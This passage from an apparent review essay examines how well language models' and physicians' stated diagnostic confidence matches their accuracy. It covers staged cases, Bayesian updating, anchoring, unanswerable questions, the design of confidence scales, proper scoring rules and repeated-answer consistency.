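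The other measures were less dependable. For GPT-4.1, agreement across repeated runs correlated with accuracy at 0.83 on the exam cases but 0.11 on the synthetic patients. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model that has mostly learned about common diseases may answer "flu" whenever a patient has a fever, even with little other information. Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about long medical terms. In one wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", the first fragment had a low probability, but the remaining fragments were then almost certain, which raised the average to 0.75. On the exam cases, however, a token-probability measure separated Llama-3.1's right answers from its wrong ones better than the best form of stated confidence did (0.77 against 0.64).

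Ren and colleagues also built MedConf, a method that makes the model check its diagnosis against the evidence. The model looks up the suspected disease in medical texts, lists the expected symptoms, marks each one as present, missing or contradicted in the patient's account, and then states its confidence. MedConf had the highest AUROC2 in all six combinations of model and dataset, at 0.67 to 0.80. Much of the gain seems to depend on the lookup. Without it, the AUROC2 for Llama-3.1 on the synthetic patients was 0.67, the same as when the model was simply asked for its confidence.

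A physician has to decide what to ask a patient, rather than receiving the findings in fifths. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) imitated the oral examinations that medical students take. The model reads a short opening, then questions and examines a simulated patient and gives a provisional diagnosis with its confidence. It then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. The table shows the results for six models from 2025 or earlier. The last column gives their accuracy when they received the whole case at once.

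| Model | Right, provisional → final | Confidence, provisional → final | Bias, provisional → final | Right with whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% → 35% | 45% → 77% | +28 → +42 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% → 23% | 33% → 59% | +21 → +36 | 61% |
| o4-mini | 15% → 32% | 38% → 78% | +23 → +46 | 63% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 8% → 23% | 49% → 70% | +41 → +47 | 52% |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta | 10% → 16% | 30% → 36% | +20 → +20 | 60% |
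| Qwen 3 | 10% → 21% | 29% → 47% | +19 → +26 | 47% |

Every model became more accurate after ordering tests, but confidence rose more than accuracy in five of the six. The exact gaps depend on the strict marking, which counted a diagnosis only if it came first on the model's list and its disease code matched the reference. Counting a match anywhere in the top five raises Gemini's final accuracy to 48%, still far below its 77% confidence. The cases also came from published case reports, which probably adds to the apparent overconfidence.

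Final confidence was close to whole-case accuracy (last column) for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, and within 20 points of it for every model except Grok. These models may have been judging how well they usually diagnose a fully described patient, without allowing for the findings they had never asked about. A tester could check this explanation by giving each model the whole case and asking for its confidence again. If that confidence hardly changes, the model isn't taking the missing findings into account.

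Letting the model choose its questions makes the test more realistic but the scores harder to compare, because each model ends up with different evidence. Fixed stages are better for measuring calibration.

### When the right probability can be calculated

In a staged vignette, the researcher knows the diagnosis but usually doesn't know how confident anyone should be at each stage. In some cases, the researcher can calculate the appropriate confidence with simple arithmetic.

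Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease. A test for it comes back positive in 90% of people who have the disease (90% sensitivity) and negative in 90% of people who don't (90% specificity). Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 without it, another 90 test positive. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 50% chance of having the disease, not 90%. A patient with a negative result has about a 1% chance, because 10 of the 820 patients who test negative have the disease.

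Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the share of people with the disease who get a given result, divided by the share of people without the disease who get it. For a positive result here, it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. For a negative result, it is 10% divided by 90%, or 1/9.

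Two more checks follow, and neither requires knowing which patients are ill. First, the order of independent findings shouldn't matter. A positive result and a negative one from equally good, independent tests should return the estimate to 10%, whichever comes first. Second, estimates shouldn't rise or fall on average as new information arrives. In the clinic, the estimate rises to 50% for 18% of patients and falls to about 1% for the other 82%, so the average stays at 10%. If someone's estimates of a disease rise on average with each new piece of information, their earlier estimates were too low or their later ones are too high. This second check works only on patients from a whole population, because estimates should rise in a set where everyone has the disease.

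Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them physicians, to estimate the probability of a diagnosis in four common situations before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one (*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 2021). A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same cases a hundred times each (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). The table gives the median estimates.

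| Condition | Moment | Evidence | Practitioners | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | Before | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| | Positive | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| | Negative | 10–19% | 50% | 25% |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | Before | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| | Positive | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| | Negative | under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart (exercise stress test) | Before | 1–4.4% | 10% | 3% |
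| | Positive | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| | Negative | 0.4–2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Urinary infection (urine culture) | Before | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| | Positive | 0–8.3% | 80% | 90% |
| | Negative | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% |

The practitioners' estimates were too high in every row. A later survey of 414 physicians in Istanbul, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, also found overestimates in all six of its scenarios.

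An estimate after a test can be wrong because the person started from the wrong probability or because they changed it by the wrong amount. Morgan and colleagues separated the two by dividing each practitioner's odds after the test by their odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the person implicitly used. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9.0, exactly what the evidence supports. The practitioners adjusted correctly for that result but had started from a probability of 20%, when the true figure was at most 1%. For a positive stress test, they used a ratio of about 21, when the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. A normal mammogram didn't lower the typical practitioner's estimate.

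The same calculation on GPT-4's median estimates makes its performance look less impressive. Its average error was smaller than the practitioners' in all four situations, both before testing and after a negative result. But its estimate for pneumonia started at 72%, and a negative X-ray, with a likelihood ratio of about a third, should have lowered it to 46%. GPT-4's new estimate was 25%, which was nearer the truth only because it had started too high and then lowered its estimate too much. The practitioners started at 80%, which should have fallen to 57%, and their new estimate of 50% was close to that. After a positive stress test, GPT-4 went from 3% to 69%, when it should have gone to about 7%. That rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, much worse than the practitioners' 21.

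GPT-4 could apply Bayes' rule when a question supplied the numbers, but it didn't do so reliably when a case described a patient. In one extra question, a disease affected 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it had 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 people there would be one true positive and about 50 false positives, so the chance of disease after a positive result is 2%. GPT-4 almost always gave this answer. The practitioners' median answer was 95%, probably because they mistook the specificity for the chance of disease.

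In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the cases to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It did about as well as GPT-4, except that its stress-test estimates were closer to the evidence. A test of current models should use new cases, because the answers to these have been public since 2021.

GPT-4 may have answered 69% because it believed that stress tests almost never give false positives, not because it made an arithmetic error. To find out, a tester has to ask for the intermediate estimates too. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a suitable design to study gender stereotypes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were told that, of a man and a woman at a hospital, one was a doctor and the other a nurse, and they estimated the chance that each was the doctor. They estimated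 again after being told that the man, or the woman, had performed surgery. The researchers also asked how likely a doctor and a nurse would each be to perform surgery, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what each model's second estimate should have been, given its other answers.

In a medical version, testers would ask the model for the probability of disease before a diagnostic test, the test's sensitivity and false positive rate, and the probability of disease after the test. They would need no reference probability, so they could use this method for diseases that nobody has good figures for. However, it detects only inconsistency, so a model with wrong but consistent beliefs would pass.

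### Early suggestions and useless details

Experiments on physicians have found two ways in which their confidence departs from the evidence, and both would be easy to test in models. First, according to Aiyer and colleagues, clinicians find an early suggested diagnosis hard to ignore and are more confident in it. They also consider fewer alternatives and give too little weight to those they think of later. When the patient history contains an error, clinicians tend towards the wrong diagnosis while their confidence stays fairly high. Second, extra information raises their confidence even when it has no diagnostic value.

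Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested the effect of something similar to an early suggestion. They used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator, and asked models at several points to estimate the chance that the patient would need one in the next 24 hours. In the main experiment, they showed the model an invented "previous estimate" and kept the patient's current data the same. Raising the invented estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average.

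A shift of 26 points may not be too much. A previous estimate from someone who had examined the patient would be real evidence, and if the current data were uninformative, a sensible reader would keep all 80 points of the difference. The model had no information showing that the researchers had made the number up. Zeng and Zhang also report that misleading numbers raised the prediction error by 26 points compared with helpful ones, but this is the same result, because when the outcome is either 0 or 1, any shift in the estimate changes the error by an equal amount.

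A simpler comparison in the same paper is more damaging, because showing the model its own genuine previous estimate raised its new estimates by 9.5 points on average. Seeing an earlier estimate shouldn't push new ones in one direction, so at least one set of estimates, those made with the earlier number visible or those made without it, must be badly calibrated. Seeing the number increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%. Instructions meant to prevent anchoring didn't solve the problem.

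All eight models in the experiment were small by current standards, and all had average errors 0.4 to 3.6 points larger when they could see their earlier estimates. The main model, Qwen3-8B, could hardly do the task. Its estimates ranked a patient who soon needed a ventilator above one who didn't only about 55% of the time. It is reasonable for a model this weak at the task to rely on any number it sees, and a stronger model might do so less.

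A better test of early suggestions, which both models and physicians could take, would state how reliable the suggestion is. Suppose a case fits pneumonia and pulmonary embolism equally well, and a triage nurse who is right 70% of the time in such cases suggests pneumonia. The probability of pneumonia should rise from 50% to 70%. A model that raises it to 90% gives the suggestion too much weight, and one that stays at 50% ignores it.

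Results on useless information conflict. Zeng and Zhang's model changed its estimate by less than one point on average when they added redundant data, and didn't change it at all in 97% of cases. This may be partly because the model could see its previous estimate and repeat it. However, strong signs of worsening raised the estimate by 45 points and strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26, so the model wasn't only repeating itself. Ren and colleagues padded patient dialogues with one or two exchanges that repeated earlier ones in different words. Llama-3.1's stated confidence in a single case varied between versions by almost half its average value, three times as much as its token probabilities did. Ren and colleagues measured how much confidence varied but not whether it rose, so their results don't show whether Llama-3.1 shares the physicians' tendency, and testers should report the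 direction of the change as well.

Some details carry a little information but get far more attention than they deserve. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar wrote pairs of cases that differed by one such detail. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and muscle aches for five days, and the reference diagnosis is a common respiratory infection. The second version adds that he came back from Nigeria a week ago, which suggests malaria. On 21 matched pairs, adding the detail raised the share of clinicians who chose the diagnosis it suggested from 2% to 28%. For three leading models of mid-2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), the rate rose from almost zero to 59%.

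The clinicians' confidence partly tracked whether they were right. When the detail was present, their confidence averaged 3.9 out of 5 for right answers and 3.4 for the tempting wrong ones.

It is unclear whether the models were wrong. Malaria is a common cause of fever in people returning from West Africa, and many doctors would want to rule it out first. The share of clinicians' answers that matched the reference diagnosis fell from 86% without the extra detail to 55% with it, so the reference diagnoses have much less independent support in the versions that matter. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to treat all models alike, which may have made the newest ones look worse than they are in normal use. Even so, the difference between clinicians and models is large, and telling the models to prioritize common causes cut their rate of tempting answers from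 51% to 26% on the full set of 100 cases.

### Cases that should not be answered

Sometimes the evidence supports none of the answers offered, or no answer at all. Griot and colleagues (2025) built MetaMedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, to test whether models can identify these cases. Some of the questions lack the correct option, and others can't be answered. Nearly all the models they tested failed to identify the unanswerable questions.

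Newer models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports a May 2026 rerun on 1,373 questions with GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC2 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing right options it noticed | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions it noticed | 25.9% | 56.2% |

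GPT-5.5 missed nearly half of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high, although its bias of about 6 points and AUROC2 of 0.82 would look respectable in most calibration tests. A model can be well calibrated over a whole set and still do poorly on the few questions it should decline to answer. GPT-4.1-nano was underconfident on Nazzal's vignettes but 23 points overconfident here.

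Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, set out to test how five models respond to missing clinical information, using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added increasingly strong warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its confidence stayed slightly below its accuracy. In the other experiment, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as a hallucination. The models differed widely in how often they chose the replacement option, and some kept picking wrong options with high confidence.

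Neither experiment removed any information about the patient. The questions that came with warnings were complete, so a model that ignored the warnings and kept its confidence steady was behaving sensibly. In the second experiment, a model could still work out the answer from the question, but it would then find that answer missing from the list, and the only "safe" choice left would be a false statement about the evidence. A model that chose a wrong option with high confidence still failed, but its failure was in not rejecting a list that lacked the correct answer.

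A model can answer when it shouldn't because it lacks medical knowledge, because it lacks facts about the patient, or because none of the answer options is right. These problems call for different responses, and a tester can separate them by making several versions of one case. The table uses pulmonary embolism as the example for the last two problems.

| Version of the case | Good response | Sign of failure |
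|---|---|---|
| A complete description of a disease the model knows little about | Low confidence; consult a reference or a specialist | A confident wrong diagnosis |
| The breathless woman without her chest pain, swollen calf and flight | Several diagnoses, none with high confidence, and a list of what to find out | About the same confidence as with the full case |
| The full case, with only pneumonia, asthma, heart failure and anxiety as options | Reject all four | High confidence in one of the four |

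The tester can tell the first two apart by giving the model different kinds of help. If the model gets the diagnosis right after reading a textbook page on the disease, it lacked knowledge. If the page doesn't help but supplying the missing findings does, it lacked facts about the patient.

The second version also requires a standard for how far confidence should fall. The best source is a hospital's own records. If 15% of breathless women in their fifties have a clot, a model that knows nothing else about such a patient should be about 15% confident in that diagnosis. Without such records, a panel of physicians could estimate the probability for the shortened case, but Morgan and colleagues' results suggest that the physicians' estimates would be too high.

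Every incomplete case also needs a complete version in the test, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. The tester can then calculate d' from how often the model says it can't answer each kind. A model that says this for 60% of incomplete cases and 50% of complete ones has a d' of 0.25, which means it can barely tell them apart. If the rate for complete cases falls to 5%, d' rises to 1.9. The 56.2% for GPT-5.5 covers only incomplete cases, but the model got 84.9% of all the questions right, so it probably didn't refuse many it could have answered.

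## How should confidence be asked for?

The way a researcher asks for confidence affects the rating. Most of the 77 clinician studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed asked for a number, usually from 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. Three used phrases such as "not sure" and "certain", and four had clinicians mark a point on a line.

### Words, lines and numbers

Doctors often express doubt in words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* cites a survey in which only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests with patients. But people disagree about what the words mean. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a person tends to read "likely" the same way each time, but one person may take it to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Experts disagree too,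 as *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) notes, and context matters, since "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty.

Words can still be used to measure AUROC2, which only requires the phrases to be in order, but bias and ECE require a number for each phrase. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to get these numbers: people assign a value to each phrase, the tester works out the values from a small set of marked answers, or a second model interprets the phrase in context. Using marked answers seems best for a hospital. If a model's "likely" diagnoses turn out right 72% of the time, the hospital can read that model's "likely" as 72%, even if others use the word differently.

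*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) treats each certainty phrase as a spread of probabilities rather than a single one, and bases the spreads for radiology on a survey of 142 radiologists. For language models, phrases and spreads that a model proposed worked better than those from people.

A confidence scale can also combine words and numbers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each listed with a ten-point range of probabilities, and replied with the phrase alone. The same list would suit physicians and give both groups the same definitions.

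Lakhlifi and colleagues used a line without numbers in the headache experiment so that physicians wouldn't anchor on particular values. A model that replies in text can't mark a line. The closest counterpart may be P(True), in which the tester shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "true". That probability can take any value from 0 to 1, and the model doesn't have to state a number. But the method works only where testers can see token probabilities.

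Small changes in the wording of the question can also affect stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared seven versions of the confidence question. Some changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100%), some changed the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"), and others used phrases instead of numbers. Stated confidence was less stable across these versions than across changes elsewhere in the prompt. Comparisons between two models, or between a model and physicians, should therefore use the same wording for all of them.

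### The numbers that models choose

Models use very little of the usual scale from 0 to 100, so it is less precise than it looks. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

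| Model | Right overall | Most common rating | Share of answers with it | Right at that rating | Share with the three most common ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 76% | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 72% | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% |

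Three ratings made up between 78% and 92% of each model's answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions but was right on only 79% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. Its ratings of 100 were therefore little help in telling which answers were right.

Other experiments found clustering. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models rated the quality of translations from 0 to 1, and every rating was a multiple of 0.1. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

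Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They tried five scales, from 0–5 to 0–100, on these six models and a seventh, and every model had its highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale. Its advantage over the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 (0.95 versus 0.92) to 0.08 for the small Llama-3-8B (0.79 versus 0.71). For GPT-5.2, the advantage stayed at 0.03 when they changed the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers. For people, they cite older research that favours five to seven categories.

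These M-ratios are hard to interpret. The questions had four options or asked for a number, and Dai and Wang calculated both d' and meta-d' from how often right and wrong answers had confidence above a cutoff. Cacioli objects to this misuse of the M-ratio.

Dai and Wang counted confidence as high when it was above 90% of the scale, or above 95% in an alternative analysis. On a 0–100 scale, the first cutoff counts every rating from 91 up as high, but on a 0–10 scale it counts only a 10. Part of the difference between scales may therefore come from where the cutoff falls relative to the ratings a model gives most often.

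Calibration error also seemed to improve on the 0–20 scale, but most of the improvement depends on how the answers are grouped. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 when each group covered an equal range of the scale, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each group held an equal number of answers. Llama-4 Maverick showed the same pattern.

Some of the published figures also conflict. If Gemini was right 79% of the time at a rating of 100 and 78% of the time overall, then about two-thirds of its right answers and two-thirds of its wrong ones were rated 100, and its AUROC2 could hardly exceed 0.6 even if its other ratings were perfectly ordered. Dai and Wang report 0.79, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

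The clustering seems real, but the case for a 0–20 scale is weak. The scale is easy to try, and a tester could find out whether it works better by comparing AUROC2 across scales on the same questions.

Dai and Wang's result on scales that don't start at zero is more useful for anyone adapting a physician experiment. When they told the models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models mostly gave ratings near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered just 3% of the range. The line in the headache experiment also started above zero, at 50%, but the physicians never saw the number. A tester who gives a model a numbered scale from 50 to 100 may get very little variation. It is probably safer to ask for the probability that the answer is right, from 0 to 100, and explain that a coin toss between two options would be 50.

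### One diagnosis or a probability for each

Of the 77 clinician studies, 24 let participants list several diagnoses. This is closer to ordinary practice but harder to score, because the list alone doesn't show how much weight participants gave each diagnosis.

Asking for a probability for every candidate solves this. Suppose two physicians see the breathless woman with the swollen calf, and both give 60% to pulmonary embolism. The first gives 30% to pneumonia and 10% to everything else. The second gives 5% to pneumonia and 35% to everything else. If she turns out to have pneumonia, a test that recorded only the leading diagnosis and its probability would score them equally. To cover several diagnoses, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for each one. The first physician then scores 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.86. The second scores 0.6² + 0.95² + 0.35² = 1.39, which is worse.

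The tester should ask a model for all the probabilities in a single reply, include "something else" as a candidate, and require a total of 100%. Asking about each candidate separately can give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, one option at a time. Only one option could be right, so the total should have been 100%, but the average total ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on how the researchers presented the option and asked for confidence.

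Dividing the numbers by their total would make them add up to 100%, but it wouldn't necessarily make them accurate. If a model gave four options 90%, 60%, 50% and 40%, the first would become 37.5%, which might be far too low.

### Before or after the answer

Clinicians in these experiments nearly always rated their confidence as they gave the diagnosis or shortly afterwards. A tester can also ask a model for its confidence before it answers. As *CALIBER* (2026) explains, confidence before answering estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while confidence afterwards concerns one particular answer. If a model solves 70% of problems of some kind, 70% would be a good rating before it attempts one. If its calculation then produces a negative blood pressure, a good rating afterwards would be close to zero.

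*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence before and after answering on 1,800 questions in each of several subjects. Confidence after answering was better calibrated in nearly every setting and predicted right answers better, but usually only modestly. The gain was largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that the question doesn't show.

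Asking a model for its confidence before it answers could still help a hospital decide which cases to give to the model and which to send straight to a specialist. With a reasoning model, though, asking before the answer may differ little from asking after it, because the model can work out the answer before it gives the rating.

A researcher can also ask for a single estimate of how many diagnoses in the whole set are correct. The physicians in the headache experiment were overconfident about single decisions but underconfident about their total, so the two questions can indicate opposite biases. If each case is put to a model in a new conversation, the model can't look back on the set. The researcher would have to show it all the cases and its answers together, or ask in advance how many of a hundred such cases it would get right. Either estimate might help a hospital decide whether to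 use the model for that kind of case, but neither could identify which diagnoses to recheck.

### When the answer is the model's own

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In their June 2026 paper, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with an answer already filled in. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The table shows how many percentage points higher average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own reply.

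| How the model gave its confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 | 8 |
| A percentage | 18 | 11 |
| One of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 22 |

The size of the effect varied widely. When the models gave a percentage, the effect was less than 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The direction is surprising, since models often lean towards agreeing with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly trusts its own process, and so treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the first version asked about "your answer" and the second about "the answer".

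The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which lowered the calibration error in their experiment. But the experiment's design made an improvement likely. They filled in all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, including many that the model would never have given. When most answers are wrong and confidence is too high, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. A good model's own answers are mostly right, so lowering its confidence in them could make it underconfident. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash was already underconfident when it rated its own answers in a second call.

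But forced wrong answers don't fully explain the effect. On mathematics problems without answer options, confidence was 10 to 20 points higher and calibration was worse when the answer appeared as the model's own.

The calibration error and Brier scores in this experiment can't show whether the models got better at spotting their errors or only lowered their ratings, so anyone who tries the method should also compare AUROC2.

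The choice also affects what the test measures. A physician who rates a diagnosis just after making it is judging their own thinking, whereas a model that rates an answer in a user's message is doing something closer to judging a colleague's work. A comparison with physicians should therefore leave the answer as the model's own. A hospital that only wants useful confidence ratings can use whichever version works better on its cases.

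### Making honesty the best policy

Even a clear question doesn't give anyone a reason to answer honestly. A physician who wants to look competent might say 95% when they feel 70% sure. A scoring rule can remove the advantage of doing this. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the person states a confidence of $f$. Under the Brier score, their average penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

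The first part of the result doesn't depend on $f$. The second is zero when $f$ equals $p$ and grows with the difference between them, so the best policy is to state the true chance, $p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One such rule might penalize people by the difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring it. The table gives the average penalties for a physician whose diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right.

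| Stated confidence | Squared difference (Brier) | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

A physician scored on the plain difference does best by claiming to be certain. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either. A model that can identify its doubtful answers can still get an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence rating, as Model A did.

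*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score for four-option questions and tells models that a pure guess should have a confidence of 25. It counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would make models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better than they are.

The rule affects physicians only if they understand it and care about the score, and a researcher can encourage both with a payment or a prize. If the score is used to train a model, it changes the model's internal numbers, so a proper rule pushes the model towards honest confidence even if no prompt mentions the rule. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models with a form of the Brier score and proves that the penalty is lowest when a model always gives the available confidence level closest to its true chance of being right. The standard reward for training reasoning models, by contrast, depends only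 on whether the answer is right, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes. With that reward, a model gains nothing by saying 60% rather than 99%.

Telling a model its score doesn't change its weights or give it anything to gain or lose. The instruction could still change its answers, because models follow instructions and their training text includes people responding to rewards. But the scoring rule would then affect the answers only as part of the prompt, and a plain request for honest probabilities might work just as well.

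In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on their answers. Answers backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and answers with very small bets were much less reliable. Accuracy was higher when models bet, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Bet size was clearly informative, but a simple percentage might have been just as informative. It is also doubtful that the models were trying to win the most coins. If the bets paid even money, a player with that goal would bet the maximum whenever the chance of being right was above 50%.

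*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) contains prompts that would allow a better test. The model has to give the probability of a patient outcome, and in some versions it is told that its answer will be scored by squared error. A tester could add a third version that scores by the plain difference instead, which rewards claims of certainty. If the model's confidence moves towards 0 or 100% in the third version, it is responding to the incentive. If its answers are the same in all three, the scoring rule has no effect. If both rules change the answers in the same way, the model is probably reacting to the mention of a score.

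A tester can also tell the model the penalty for errors. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions give the confidence above which a model should answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. A penalty of three points gives a threshold of 75%. The AA-Omniscience test subtracts one point for an error, which corresponds to 50%. A tester can repeat the questions with several thresholds and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises, without asking it to give its confidence as a number.

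### Stated confidence or repeated answers?

Testers can estimate a model's confidence from how consistent its answers are, instead of asking for it. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared stated confidence with answer consistency on 94 diagnostic quizzes from a Korean ultrasound society. (They are a separate group from the Han and colleagues who tested o3 and o4-mini.) Each case had medical images, a short description of the patient and five possible answers. On the median case, 59% of the society's users, mainly radiologists and trainees, answered correctly.

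Four models answered every case 20 times and stated their confidence as a percentage each time. Han and colleagues also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average stated confidence in it. For example, an answer that appeared in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% would score 48%. The last three columns of the table show the AUROC2 of each measure.

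| Model | Right (most common answer) | First stated confidence | Agreement across 20 runs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Gemini's first stated confidence was barely better than chance at predicting whether it was right, but agreement between its runs was a good predictor. For the other three models, the two measures were too close to rank with 94 cases. Most of the figures are uncertain by about ±0.1.

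The combined score had the highest AUROC2 for three of the four models, though its lead over agreement alone was small. Its calibration error was the lowest or nearly the lowest for every model. For Claude it was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for the first stated confidence. But the score multiplies two percentages, so it can never be higher than either, and lowering the confidence of overconfident models was likely to improve their calibration anyway. The same formula would make a well-calibrated model look underconfident. Han and colleagues devised the score after collecting the data and say it needs testing on other cases.

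Repeated answers can also agree because the model keeps making the same mistake. GPT-4o was right on 47% of the cases and Gemini on 72%, but their answers were about equally repeatable, so GPT-4o must have repeated many of its mistakes.

This result partly conflicts with the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, in which stated confidence was a much better guide than agreement between runs. They compared each answer with only three more runs, which allows few levels of agreement and produces many ties. Diagnosing from images is also very different from recalling facts. A hospital would need to compare the measures on its own cases and with its own model.

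Han and colleagues didn't measure token probability. Ren and colleagues did in their staged cases, and whether it did better than stated confidence depended on the model and the dataset. In earlier experiments on written cases, with GPT-4 and models of its time, answer consistency mostly did best. Token probability did better than stated confidence in the oldest models but worse in GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the ranking can change from one generation of models to the next.

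Collecting repeated answers also takes more time and computation. GPT-5 took about 70 seconds to answer one ultrasound case once and almost half an hour to answer it 20 times, and it processed about 20 times as much text. Han and colleagues found that around ten runs were enough for stable results. A tester who asks for a percentage in every run can use the same data to work out how much the extra runs add to the first answer.

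## Does confidence change what is done next?

Suppose two physicians are each 60% sure that a breathless woman with a swollen calf has a clot. One orders a CT scan to find out, and the other starts blood thinners without investigating further. A test that records only diagnoses and confidence ratings would score them the same, although only the first acted on the doubt.

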